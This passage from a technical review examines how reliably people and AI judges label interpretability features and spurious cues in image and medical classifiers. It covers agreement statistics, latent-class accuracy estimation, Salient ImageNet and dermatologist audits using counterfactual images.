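They agreed less when they had to classify whether input and output express the same concept, express different but related concepts, or have no clear relation. They chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.576. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.38 to 0.78, so 40 features are too few to tell whether agreement was fairly weak or fairly good.

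The study's design probably raised the plausibility figure. The sample deliberately included explanations with low, middle and high scores, and it is easier to agree about the extremes. Both raters also judged existing explanations, which leaves less room for disagreement than writing them. And since both had interpretability expertise, we can't infer from the result how consistent two lay people or two doctors would be.

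### Does expertise explain the disagreement?

Chouman and colleagues studied a different task and found almost no agreement among raters. Their system answers questions about the units of a neural network, such as what a particular filter detects. People rated its answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness. Nine evaluators made 315 evaluations of answers about a network that generates faces, and nine made 297 about the image classifier. The intraclass correlations for a single rater averaged 0.066 and 0.060. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.022 and −0.009, which is no better than chance.

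Chouman and colleagues argue that this reflects expertise rather than random disagreement. Experts gave lower scores than beginners, by 0.41 points for the first network and 0.65 for the second. The study used the "absolute agreement" version of the intraclass correlation, which falls when one group scores lower than another, even if everyone ranks the answers in the same order.

The paper's figures show that the gap is much too small to explain the result. For the first network, 46% of pairs of ratings differed by one point and 22% by two or more, so the average squared difference between two ratings was at least 0.46 × 1² + 0.22 × 2², or about 1.3. If there were equal numbers of beginners, intermediates and experts, the differences between the groups' average scores account for about 0.1 of this, or 7%. For the second network, the share is about 12%. Removing the effect of expertise entirely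 would raise both intraclass correlations to only about 0.07.

Chouman and colleagues also say that evaluators agreed on which of the seven qualities were strongest. They cite Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.260 for the first network and 0.083 for the second. Nine people ranking at random would average 1/9, or about 0.11, so there is no sign of agreement for the second network. Their remaining argument is that more than three quarters of ratings were within a point of each other, but that is easy to achieve on a five-point scale when most scores are near 4.

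A better explanation may be that the answers differed little in quality, a problem Koo and Li warn about. All the answers about a network came from the same system, and average scores on the seven qualities ranged only from 3.8 to 4.2. If the answers were about equally good, even excellent raters would have had few real differences to agree on. The study therefore doesn't show that people cannot judge such answers, but it also gives no reason to trust their individual scores.

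It also doesn't show that the experts' lower scores were more accurate. For the first network, experts scored the answers 3.63 for correctness and beginners scored them 4.29. In an automatic check, at least 94% of the system's answers quoted figures that matched the stored measurements. The experts may have objected to something this check could not detect, or may just have been stricter.

### DECODE

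DECODE, a tool that Kim and colleagues built for interpretability researchers, uses agreement among three language models as a substitute for an answer key. Each model describes a feature independently, and the tool splits the descriptions into phrases and groups those with similar meanings. Each model's phrases share a total weight of 1. A group's weight counts in full if all three models contributed to it, by half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The consensus score is the total divided by 3. If each model writes a single phrase, the score is 1 when all three match and 0.33 (½ × 2 / 3) when only two do.

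Kim and colleagues recognised that the three models might share a bias, so DECODE also tests whether each description can be used to distinguish passages that activate the feature from those that don't. A person then examines the evidence and places the feature in one of five categories. Three concern the description, which may be good, may have missed a pattern in the wording, or may have missed the context. The other two cover faults in the feature itself. Its examples may have nothing in common ("noisy activation"), or it may share a concept arbitrarily with another feature.

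Three interpretability researchers used DECODE on 16,384 features of the language model Gemma-2-9B. In about two hours each, they assigned final categories by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features, and a classifier trained on their labels sorted the rest. Kappa between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. They differed mainly in how readily they called a description good rather than the feature noisy.

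To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one researcher had sorted by hand. They scored each set of labels with F1, which combines the share of a category's features that were found (its sensitivity) with the share of features placed in the category that belong there:

F1 = 2 × found × belonging / (found + belonging)

Macro-F1 is the average over the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

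| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic thresholds, no human | 0.36 |
| One researcher, including the classifier's labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| One researcher, labels made by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One researcher, the classifier's labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Two researchers pooled | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three researchers pooled | 0.62 |

Individual researchers scored about the same as the automatic thresholds but made opposite mistakes. The thresholds found only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well described. The researchers found 67–87% of the noisy features but missed more of the good descriptions. The researchers' mistakes are usually safer for an audit, because a confident description of a meaningless feature can mislead everyone who relies on it.

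Kim and colleagues recommend pooling several experts' judgements, since three together scored 0.62 and one alone about 0.4. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with a researcher's own judgement, which accounted for a gain of 158 labels summed over the three researchers. Experts correcting each other contributed much less, because only 33 of the 233 features had hand-made labels from more than one researcher, and majority voting on these produced a net gain of 9 correct labels. The pooled score is about the same as each researcher's own score on the features they examined personally. The study is therefore better evidence for having people examine more features than for having more people examine the same ones.

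The study by Kim and colleagues also shows how consensus can mislead. One researcher read the description the models had agreed on before looking at the activating examples. For one feature, the description was "missing". The researcher searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description, but later saw that the pattern was there in other words, such as "citation omitted". The same researcher reversed two more verdicts for similar reasons. The other two researchers formed their own view of the examples first and did not show this anchoring. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but showing the examples before the consensus, as Kim and colleagues suggest, takes almost no extra effort.

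The reference set may have the same problem. One of the tool's developers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled the 233 features separately, and the developer consulted the model's reasons before settling each label. Kim and colleagues say the final labels reflect one author's reading of the categories and are not ground truth. A score of 0.62 therefore measures agreement with that author, and the researchers' true accuracy could be higher or lower.

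### Agreement is not accuracy

Labelers who share a misconception can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose an audit of 100 features includes 10 spurious ones, 5 of which detect chest drains. Two lay labelers mistake the drains for good evidence of a collapsed lung, so they miss those 5 features but flag the other 5. Their kappa is 1, but their sensitivity is only 0.5. If a radiologist joined them and correctly flagged all 10, average agreement would fall, and the lay labelers would overrule the radiologist on the chest-drain features in a majority vote.

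Uncertainty measures based on disagreement also miss errors that the whole panel shares. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of AI judges, examined one such measure, vote entropy, which is highest when a panel splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous. A unanimous panel therefore scores zero whether it is right or wrong. An overseer who sends only disputed features to a specialist would never send the drains.

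Requiring labelers to agree unanimously helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three labelers each have the earlier sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9, and 13.8% of the features are spurious. If the labelers err independently and the overseer removes only features that all three flag, 99% of the removed features are spurious, but the overseer misses about half of the spurious ones. If the labelers always make the same mistakes, only 56% of the removed features are spurious, the same as with one labeler. Mu and Chen required three runs of one language model to agree before they removed a feature. Repeated runs can cancel out random variation, but they will not correct mistakes the model consistently makes about hospital notes.

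Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much AI judges share their errors when they choose the better of two answers. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For a panel of ten judges, made by giving five small models two kinds of prompt each, ρ was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 judges. Choosing an answer is a different task from judging a feature, and no one has made the same measurement for people who label features. But lay labelers who lack the same piece of medical knowledge have an obvious reason to err together.

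### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops a way to estimate each labeler's accuracy from the labels alone. The method was designed for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and the true one is unavailable. Methods of this kind are called latent-truth or latent-class models because they treat the true label as a hidden quantity to estimate.

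Applied to features, the procedure works as follows:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each labeler with the guess to estimate their sensitivity and specificity, and estimate the base rate.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each feature is spurious, giving more weight to the labelers who appear more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

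In step 3, for three labelers of whom the first two flag a feature and the third does not, the odds that it is spurious are

[π · s₁ · s₂ · (1 − s₃)] / [(1 − π) · (1 − c₁) · (1 − c₂) · c₃]

If all three have the rates used earlier, the probability is 69%. It rises to 99% if all three flag the feature and falls to 6% if only one does.

It may seem strange that labels alone can reveal who is accurate. The reason is that, if labelers err independently, the only thing that can make their answers rise and fall together is the truth. The covariance between the flags of labelers i and j is then

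Cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π) · (sᵢ + cᵢ − 1) · (sⱼ + cⱼ − 1)

The quantity s + c − 1 is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one who guesses. Three labelers give three pairwise covariances, which are enough to compare the labelers. For example, the first labeler's value of s + c − 1 divided by the third's is C₁₂/C₂₃.

The same formula shows how shared errors break the method. Suppose the three labelers are equally good, but the first two have the same training and always give the same answer. C₁₂ is then 2.7 times as large as C₂₃. The procedure attributes the whole difference to accuracy. Its best fit estimates that the first two labelers are perfect and that the third has a sensitivity of 0.49, when the true value is 0.8. If the third labeler were a specialist and the other two shared a lay misconception, the procedure would underestimate the specialist's accuracy because the specialist disagreed with them.

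Adding more labelers may not solve this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that assumes judges are independent can keep getting a constant share of items wrong however many judges vote, even when every judge is better than chance. This happens when the judges sometimes all choose the same wrong answer, because the method counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence. The paper's proposed model, which accounts for dependence between judges, did better than older methods on three sets of real judgements about relevance, toxicity and summaries.

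Labelers can also make the same errors because some items are harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that the Dawid–Skene model gives each labeler fixed error rates and has no term for item difficulty. A lay labeler might be right about nearly every feature that marks lettering or tubes and wrong about nearly every one that requires knowledge of anatomy. An average error rate would not be accurate for either group of features, and all the lay labelers would fail on the same ones.

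Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test for comparison. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that models can allow for tests whose results are linked, but researchers often don't know whether such links exist. Three labelers choosing between two labels can produce eight combinations of votes, which provide seven independent frequencies. The basic model needs all seven to estimate the base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities, so the votes can't also be used to test whether the labelers err independently.

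Hossain and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against a small set of examples with trusted answers, which shows both how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a feature audit, planted cues could provide some of these answers. But the set still has to be reasonably large. If a labeler catches 16 of 20 planted features, their estimated sensitivity is 0.8, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so they could plausibly miss anywhere from one spurious feature in twelve to two in five.

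## What lay labelers are shown and what they can tell from it

An answer key shows how often a labeler is wrong but not why. One common reason is that the labeler sees only evidence about the feature, such as example inputs or a heatmap, rather than the feature itself. Each kind of evidence leaves out something the labeler must already know. Lay people interpret this evidence well when it shows everyday things, but they do worse when the subject is unfamiliar or when no one has told them what kind of cue to look for.

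### Activating examples

Activating examples can reveal what a feature responds to if the labeler recognises what the examples have in common. Anyone who sees five photographs of flowers will recognise at once that they all show flowers. Five images of prostate tissue may all contain cribriform glands, which have a sieve-like pattern of holes and are linked to worse outcomes in cancer patients. A labeler who has never heard of these glands may notice only that the images are all pink and purple.

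Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much ten people could learn from everyday photographs about the features of an object-recognition network. For each feature, participants saw photographs that activated it strongly and others that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably close to the best that people can do, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation and participants learned the right answer after each choice.

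A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between lay participants and experts (p = 0.44), but with so few people it could have missed a small one. The experts specialized in neural networks rather than in the subject of the photographs. The result suggests that interpretability expertise adds little when people describe everyday images, but the experiment didn't test whether a doctor would do better than a lay person on medical ones.

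In the second experiment, participants were right 91% of the time when shown nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs, but only 73% of the time when shown a single strongly activating one. Several things often appear together in strongly activating photographs, and the weakly activating ones help show which of them the feature tracks. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) sorted photographs of otters by how strongly they activated features for the surroundings. The top photographs showed otters in water and the bottom ones showed otters on land, which makes it easy to see that the features track water rather than otters.

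With text, labelers often see too little of each example. The five doctoral students who tested the tool built by Kerrigan and colleagues saw only a few words on either side of the most active token, and they commonly asked for the whole article. Words outside the snippet can influence a feature, so a feature did not always respond the same way when a user copied a snippet into the tool's test box. The students also found features that were active on many of the classifier's apparent mistakes. They couldn't tell from the snippets whether the classifier or the article's label was wrong, and a subject expert would have the same difficulty.

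Lay people can still learn a lot about a feature from text examples. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators with high-school-level English described 30 features of the language model Gemma-2-2B and predicted when they would be active. Their predictions matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. But this measures agreement, not accuracy, and it may be high partly because most features are inactive on most passages. Scores derived from the annotators' answers and from GPT-5-mini's correlated at only 0.74.

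### Heatmaps and exaggerated images

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that activate a feature or influence a model's answer. This helps when the activating examples have several things in common. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) describes a feature whose top images all showed ground, water and sky, and the heatmaps made clear that it responded to the ground. Another feature's heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, so Singla and Feizi altered the photograph to make the feature more active. The altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

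Exaggerated images are easiest to interpret when the network has been through adversarial training, which makes it resistant to tiny input changes designed to mislead it. With ordinary networks, the alterations often look like noise. Images generated from scratch to maximise a feature's activity are also less informative than real photographs. Borowski and colleagues found that participants were 82% accurate with such images and 92% accurate with photographs in their first experiment, and 72% and 91% accurate in their second. Generated images are therefore better as a supplement to real examples than as a replacement.

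Heatmaps can teach lay people how a model behaves even in a subject they don't know. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants studied images with a classifier's answers, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers on new images without heatmaps.

One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had seen no heatmaps correctly predicted its answers 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had seen the best type of heatmap. For a classifier of leaves, which are very hard for non-experts to classify, the best heatmaps raised participants' accuracy at predicting its answers from 78.6% to 86.3%. These participants learned something about which parts of a leaf the classifier used, but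 not whether a botanist would use the same parts.

No type of heatmap helped overall on a third set of images, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps tended to fail when people could not tell what in the coloured area mattered. A heatmap shows only a location, so the labeler has to name what is there.

In medicine, naming a feature may take a specialist. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used tissue samples on which three pathologists had already outlined and named structures that matter for grading prostate cancer. They trained an SAE further so that small sets of its features predicted the outlines, which let them name 69 of its 2,048 features after six structures. An overseer with no medical training could then look up whether the grading rules use a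 named structure.

The named features also influenced the grade. Removing those for a given cancer pattern eliminated 49–98% of the model's predictions of that pattern, more than removing any of 20 random sets of equally active features. But the grading network also uses the 1,979 unnamed features. If the model relied on a stain or a scanner artifact, the feature for it would probably be among these.

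### Promoted words

For a language model, the labeler can also see which words a feature makes more likely. These words show the feature's effect on the output, which activating examples don't. Finding them takes little compute, because researchers can calculate them from the model's weights without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, an AI judge had to decide whether a feature had a recognisable meaning using only the five words it promoted most. The labeler needs to know what the words mean and what connects them. A lay person shown five drug names learns little without knowing that all five treat the same disease.

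Features in a classifier that outputs only a label don't promote words, so Kerrigan and colleagues plot the average probability that the classifier gives each label as the feature becomes more active. This shows which label the feature goes with, but a feature that detects chest drains, which are used to treat collapsed lungs, would look just as good on this plot as one that detects a real sign of a collapsed lung.

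Word clouds of the input words that activate a feature can expose a bias that people would recognise without special knowledge. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, examined a toxic-comment classifier that other researchers had retrained because an earlier version treated mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues simplified its last layer so that each answer depended on only a few features. Words of this kind made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against toxicity, so the retraining had reversed the bias instead of removing it. Adding "christianity" to comments that the simplified classifier had correctly labelled toxic changed its answer 74.4% of the time.

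### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi asked lay people to sort features into legitimate and spurious ones on a large scale. They worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "drake" and "seatbelt", and chose 232 classes on which various models had especially high or low accuracy. The features were single units in the last layer before the output of an adversarially trained network. For each class i, they kept the five units j with the highest importance:

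importance = (average activity of unit j on images the network assigns to class i) × (weight of unit j for class i)

Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each of the 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature. They saw the five images that most activated the feature among those the network assigned to the class, with heatmaps and exaggerated versions. They also saw the class's name and definition, links to Wikipedia and three typical photographs. The workers chose whether the feature focused on the main object, on separate objects or on the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If most of the five chose separate objects or background, Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious for that class.

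By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 pairs (13.8%) were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than among the top three, so checking more than five features per class would probably reveal more of them.

In a second study, Singla and Feizi tested whether a judgement based on five images holds for other images. For each spurious feature, they took the class's 65 most strongly activating images and showed workers the heatmaps of the top five and bottom five. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), most workers said the heatmaps of both groups highlighted the same thing. So the description usually held for all 65 images, thirteen times as many as the original workers had seen.

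The researchers also added noise to the areas that the heatmaps marked and measured how much accuracy an ordinary network lost. The network normally scored 95.4% on photographs of drakes. Noise in any area the workers had labeled spurious, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in the areas they had labeled legitimate, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. This confirms that the network depended on the water, but not that the workers were right to call the water spurious, because noise would also lower accuracy if it covered something the network was right to use.

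Wang and colleagues later extended the study to all 1,000 classes. Of 5,000 pairs, 630 (12.6%) were spurious, nearly the same rate as before.

### When "part of the object" is a good test

The workers said only where a feature was, so they were not really judging its relevance. The researchers classified the feature from that answer, counting it as legitimate if it is always part of the object and spurious if it merely tends to appear with it. Wong and colleagues used a similar question in an earlier study of ImageNet and explained that they chose this notion of a spurious correlation because people can easily verify it.

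The question works well for everyday objects because each label names a physical thing whose parts everyone knows. For example, fingers often appear in photographs of sticking plasters, but they aren't part of a plaster. The question also allows a feature to be legitimate for one class and spurious for another. Wang and colleagues found that a flower feature was legitimate for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

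People seem to agree much less when they judge relevance directly. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), six computer science graduate students looked for spurious concepts in classifiers that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs. Some classifiers used visual patterns, and the students marked any that did not focus on the correct object. Their average agreement was 97.9% for the birds and 82.4% for the pets. Other classifiers used concepts in words, such as "beach" or "olive upper tail", and the students marked those that seemed "irrelevant or non-causal". Agreement fell to 51.4% for the birds and 44.8% for the pets.

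If these are shares of all concepts, the lower figures are about what two people would get by tossing coins. The change of question may not be the only reason, since the students also saw words instead of pictures, and some of the words require knowledge of birds. Their verdicts were still useful on average. In the classifier that used words, a retraining method designed for such feedback raised accuracy on the worst group of bird images from 25.8% to 51.9%. Removing the marked concepts without retraining instead lowered it to 13.9%.

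In medical images, a feature's location is a poor guide to its relevance because the label usually names a condition, not an object. A lay labeler could locate a feature correctly and still misjudge whether it is relevant. On a chest X-ray, they might accept breast tissue as relevant because it is part of the patient's body, but a classifier that used it to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) would be relying on the patient's sex. They might also take the lung to be the main object and dismiss the dark space between it and the chest wall as background, although that space is the air that defines a pneumothorax.

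Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss cues that have no location, such as gender or race, because neither a heatmap nor an exaggerated image can display them. Weakly activating examples may partly solve this. In a collection of celebrity portraits, Wang and colleagues found a feature that was supposed to help identify hair colour but whose heatmaps marked faces. The people in the top images all appeared to be of one race and those in the bottom images of another, which suggested that the classifier was using skin colour. The heatmaps alone would have shown only that the feature involved faces.

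### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, directly tested how a lack of subject knowledge affects people's judgments of a classifier's answers, though not of its features. The 96 participants were native English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland. Each judged answers for handwritten digits in both the familiar 0–9 script and Kannada, a script used in southern India. Half started with Kannada.

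Each participant saw 21 images per script, of which the classifier had read 12 correctly and 9 wrongly. The researchers matched the two sets for visual similarity. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its label. With each of the classifier's answers, they saw the three most similar images from its training data as an explanation. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the answer was correct and how helpful the explanation was.

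| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers spotted | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.15 | 3.15 |

The percentages leave out undecided ratings of 3, so participants spotted at most 43% of all the wrong Kannada answers. The script had a very large effect on the ratings, accounting for 77% of the variation left after other effects (partial η² = 0.77). Participants could compare a Kannada digit with the typical image, but they didn't know how much a handwritten digit can vary before it becomes a different one.

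Every participant saw explanations, and the gap between the scripts was still wide. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped people spot wrong Kannada answers, because no group judged the digits without them, although Ford and Keane conclude that they did not help. Participants found the explanations about as helpful for wrong Kannada answers (3.71 out of 5) as for wrong answers in the familiar script (3.49), even though they caught far fewer of the Kannada mistakes. They also spent the same time on both, about 15.4 seconds, so they did not compensate for the harder script by looking longer.

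People who didn't know the script mostly accepted the classifier's output. If lay labelers in an audit treat unfamiliar features the same way, they will leave spurious features in the model more often than they remove legitimate ones. This is a guess from a different task, however, and labelers told to look for faults might be more suspicious.

### When no one has named the cue

Lay people may also miss a cue that they would easily recognise if told about it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared only with one label, such as the youngest age group in the hand X-rays.

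To confirm that a model had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the model had assigned other labels. They called the model spurious if this switched its prediction to the cue's label more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score on which 1 means identical, 0.2–0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The scores below are for the tag on hand X-rays, across four types of heatmap.

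| Question | Heatmaps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the heatmap mark a cue the user knows about? | Spurious model on images with the tag, against an ideal heatmap of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 |
| Could an unknown cue go unnoticed? | Spurious and normal models on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 |
| Could a normal model look spurious? | Spurious and normal models on images with the tag | 0.51–0.68 |

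The heatmaps did mark the tag when the user had an image that contained it. They also tended to mark it when the model was not using it, which could lead a labeler to reject a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle row that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown cue. The scores only partly support this. For three of the four types they were 0.35–0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the heatmaps had changed. But an auditor with only one model would have nothing to compare them with.

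None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the user knew to look for it. This is probably because the user can't tell from a coloured background whether the model is responding to the blur or to whatever is in the background. Another method, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It can only test concepts that someone has already thought of.

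The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
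|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model, although people who saw heatmaps or named concepts rated it a point lower than the normal one. With a warning, only people who saw named concepts rejected it. But the warning also lowered ratings of the normal model by a point, both in that group and among people who saw no explanation, so some of the extra caution was indiscriminate.

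Adebayo and colleagues write that "domain expertise is ultimately required" to decide that a signal is spurious, which they define as having no meaningful connection to the process that produced the data. Their experiments don't test this claim, because they didn't compare participants with and without knowledge of the subject. The claim is too strong for everyday objects, where Mechanical Turk workers gave sensible verdicts with only a definition and some photographs. It is much more plausible for medical images, since a lay person can't work out from an X-ray why a tube or a tag is there.

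Domain expertise would not have been enough in these experiments either. A radiologist looking at a heatmap of a blurred background would also see only a coloured background. Their expertise would help once someone had identified the blur, because blur on an X-ray can be a fault of the machine or a sign that the patient was in too much pain to keep still.

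## What dermatologists and radiologists add to an audit

A counterfactual image is an image altered just enough to change a model's prediction. It shows what matters to the model, whereas a heatmap shows only where, so a doctor can compare the two versions of the image and name what differs. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used such images to audit five classifiers that try to tell melanoma from harmless skin growths that look like it. Two are smartphone apps for the public. The journal version appeared later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

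In the audit, two dermatologists named the visible properties that affected each classifier's output, and the team then considered whether a classifier ought to use those properties. The audit did not examine internal features, but the dermatologists' task was close to making description judgements about features.

### Two versions of one image

Suppose a classifier f gives each image x a score f(x) between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the growth is more likely to be malignant. The team divided this range into ten bins, numbered c = 0 to 9. They then trained a generator G, a network that redraws the image so that its score falls in a chosen bin. The training had three goals:

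1. The new image should look real.
2. Its score should be near the middle of the chosen bin, so that f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05.
3. The change should be reversible. If c is the original image's bin and c′ is any bin, then G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x.

The third goal stops the generator from swapping the growth for a completely different one, because it could not then recover the original.

For each image, the generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant, and the dermatologists compared these two with each other. Any general side effect of redrawing should appear in both versions, so the dermatologists would be less likely to mistake it for something the classifier uses.

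A second network, trained to tell generated images from real ones, enforces the first goal. In an earlier version of the method, it compared generated images only with real images that had similar scores. If high-scoring real images happened to contain more rulers, adding rulers to high-scoring generated images would help them pass as real, even if rulers had no effect on the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues prevented this by using real images with any score. They conclude that every difference within a pair matters to the classifier, which is slightly too strong, because the third goal allows any change that the generator can undo, even one that doesn't affect the score.

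### What the dermatologists saw

Both dermatologists were board-certified and had six years of experience. They examined pairs made from 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. With five classifiers, that makes 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

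The dermatologists worked separately and did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version it had called malignant. Withholding this information matters because a biased model's answers can mislead clinicians too. For each pair, they first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, they used their own words, such as "skin lines more prominent". The team grouped these phrases into standard terms for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

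They noted darker pigmentation of the growth in most pairs, more often than any other difference. The classifiers usually treated darker pigmentation as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. Several also responded to other recognised signs, including more colours, an atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines) and a blue-white veil over the growth.

The skin around the growth also affected the predictions, but less consistently:

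- Hair usually made a dermoscopic image look more benign to the classifiers, but it could have the opposite effect in ordinary photographs.
- Prominent skin grooves made two of the classifiers, Scanoma and ModelDerm, more likely to predict a benign growth.
- Brown spots and a pinker background pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant".
- Darker surrounding skin pushed predictions towards "malignant". In ordinary photographs, it was the second most common difference.

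The generated images could not show whether the darker background represented a darker skin tone or poorer lighting. A classifier should not call a growth malignant for either reason, so the verdict hardly depends on which one it was.

The kappa values in the main results measure agreement between each dermatologist and each classifier, not between the two dermatologists. Agreement was generally positive, but it was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, where the dermatologists tended to be more suspicious of the version of an image that ModelDerm classified as benign. Scanoma's outputs agreed most with the dermatologists' impressions, but other classifiers were more accurate, so such agreement is a poor substitute for testing accuracy.

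The team averaged the two dermatologists' answers, so a difference that one noted in every pair and the other never noted would get the same score as one that both noted in half the pairs. Without a figure for agreement between the dermatologists, it is hard to tell how much the list of differences depends on who made it.

### Checking one label by changing the colour

DeGrave and colleagues tested the label "pinker background" without generated images. The dermatologists had noted this difference in up to 42% of the pairs for one classifier. The team shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection by a fixed amount in various directions and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign predictions and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, as expected from the labels. The largest change for any colour shift was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score.

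This is good evidence that the dermatologists had described a real influence on the classifiers. It also helps with the relevance judgement by showing that the classifiers were not just responding to inflamed skin, since the shift changed the whole image evenly, as a different lamp or camera setting would. But colour is unusually easy to change on its own. The team had no reliable way to add or remove a pigment network without changing anything else, so they did not test most of the other labels this way.

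### Accepted, undesirable and debatable cues

The blinded comparison produced only descriptions of the cues. DeGrave and colleagues judged the cues' relevance by reviewing the medical literature and drawing on the opinions of two board-certified dermatologists. In their discussion, the cues fall into roughly three groups, shown below with the reasons.

| Cue | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Darker growth, more colours, atypical pigment network, blue-white veil | Accepted | Dermatologists use these signs to diagnose melanoma |
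| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Debatable | They may reflect age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor, but no established diagnostic guideline includes them |
| Redness | Debatable | A pink rim can accompany melanoma, but also some irritated harmless growths |
| Hair and skin grooves | Debatable | They may indicate where on the body the growth is, and grooves may also reflect age or sun exposure |
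| Lighting and colour balance | Almost certainly undesirable | They probably reflect how someone took or processed the picture |

DeGrave and colleagues call the middle group cues of "debatable medical relevance". Expertise explained why these cases are difficult but did not settle them. A lay labeler would probably reject hair because it is not part of the growth. A dermatologist knows that hair may carry information about the body site, and then has to decide whether a melanoma classifier should use that information. DeGrave and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point, since they list hair among the debatable cues but call it "likely irrelevant" when discussing a particular mistake.

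No lay people labeled the same pairs, so the audit did not measure how much the dermatologists added. Still, a lay labeler could probably have described most of the background cues, since anyone can see that one picture is pinker or hairier than another. They could also have rejected colour balance, because everyone knows that skin looks different under different lights.

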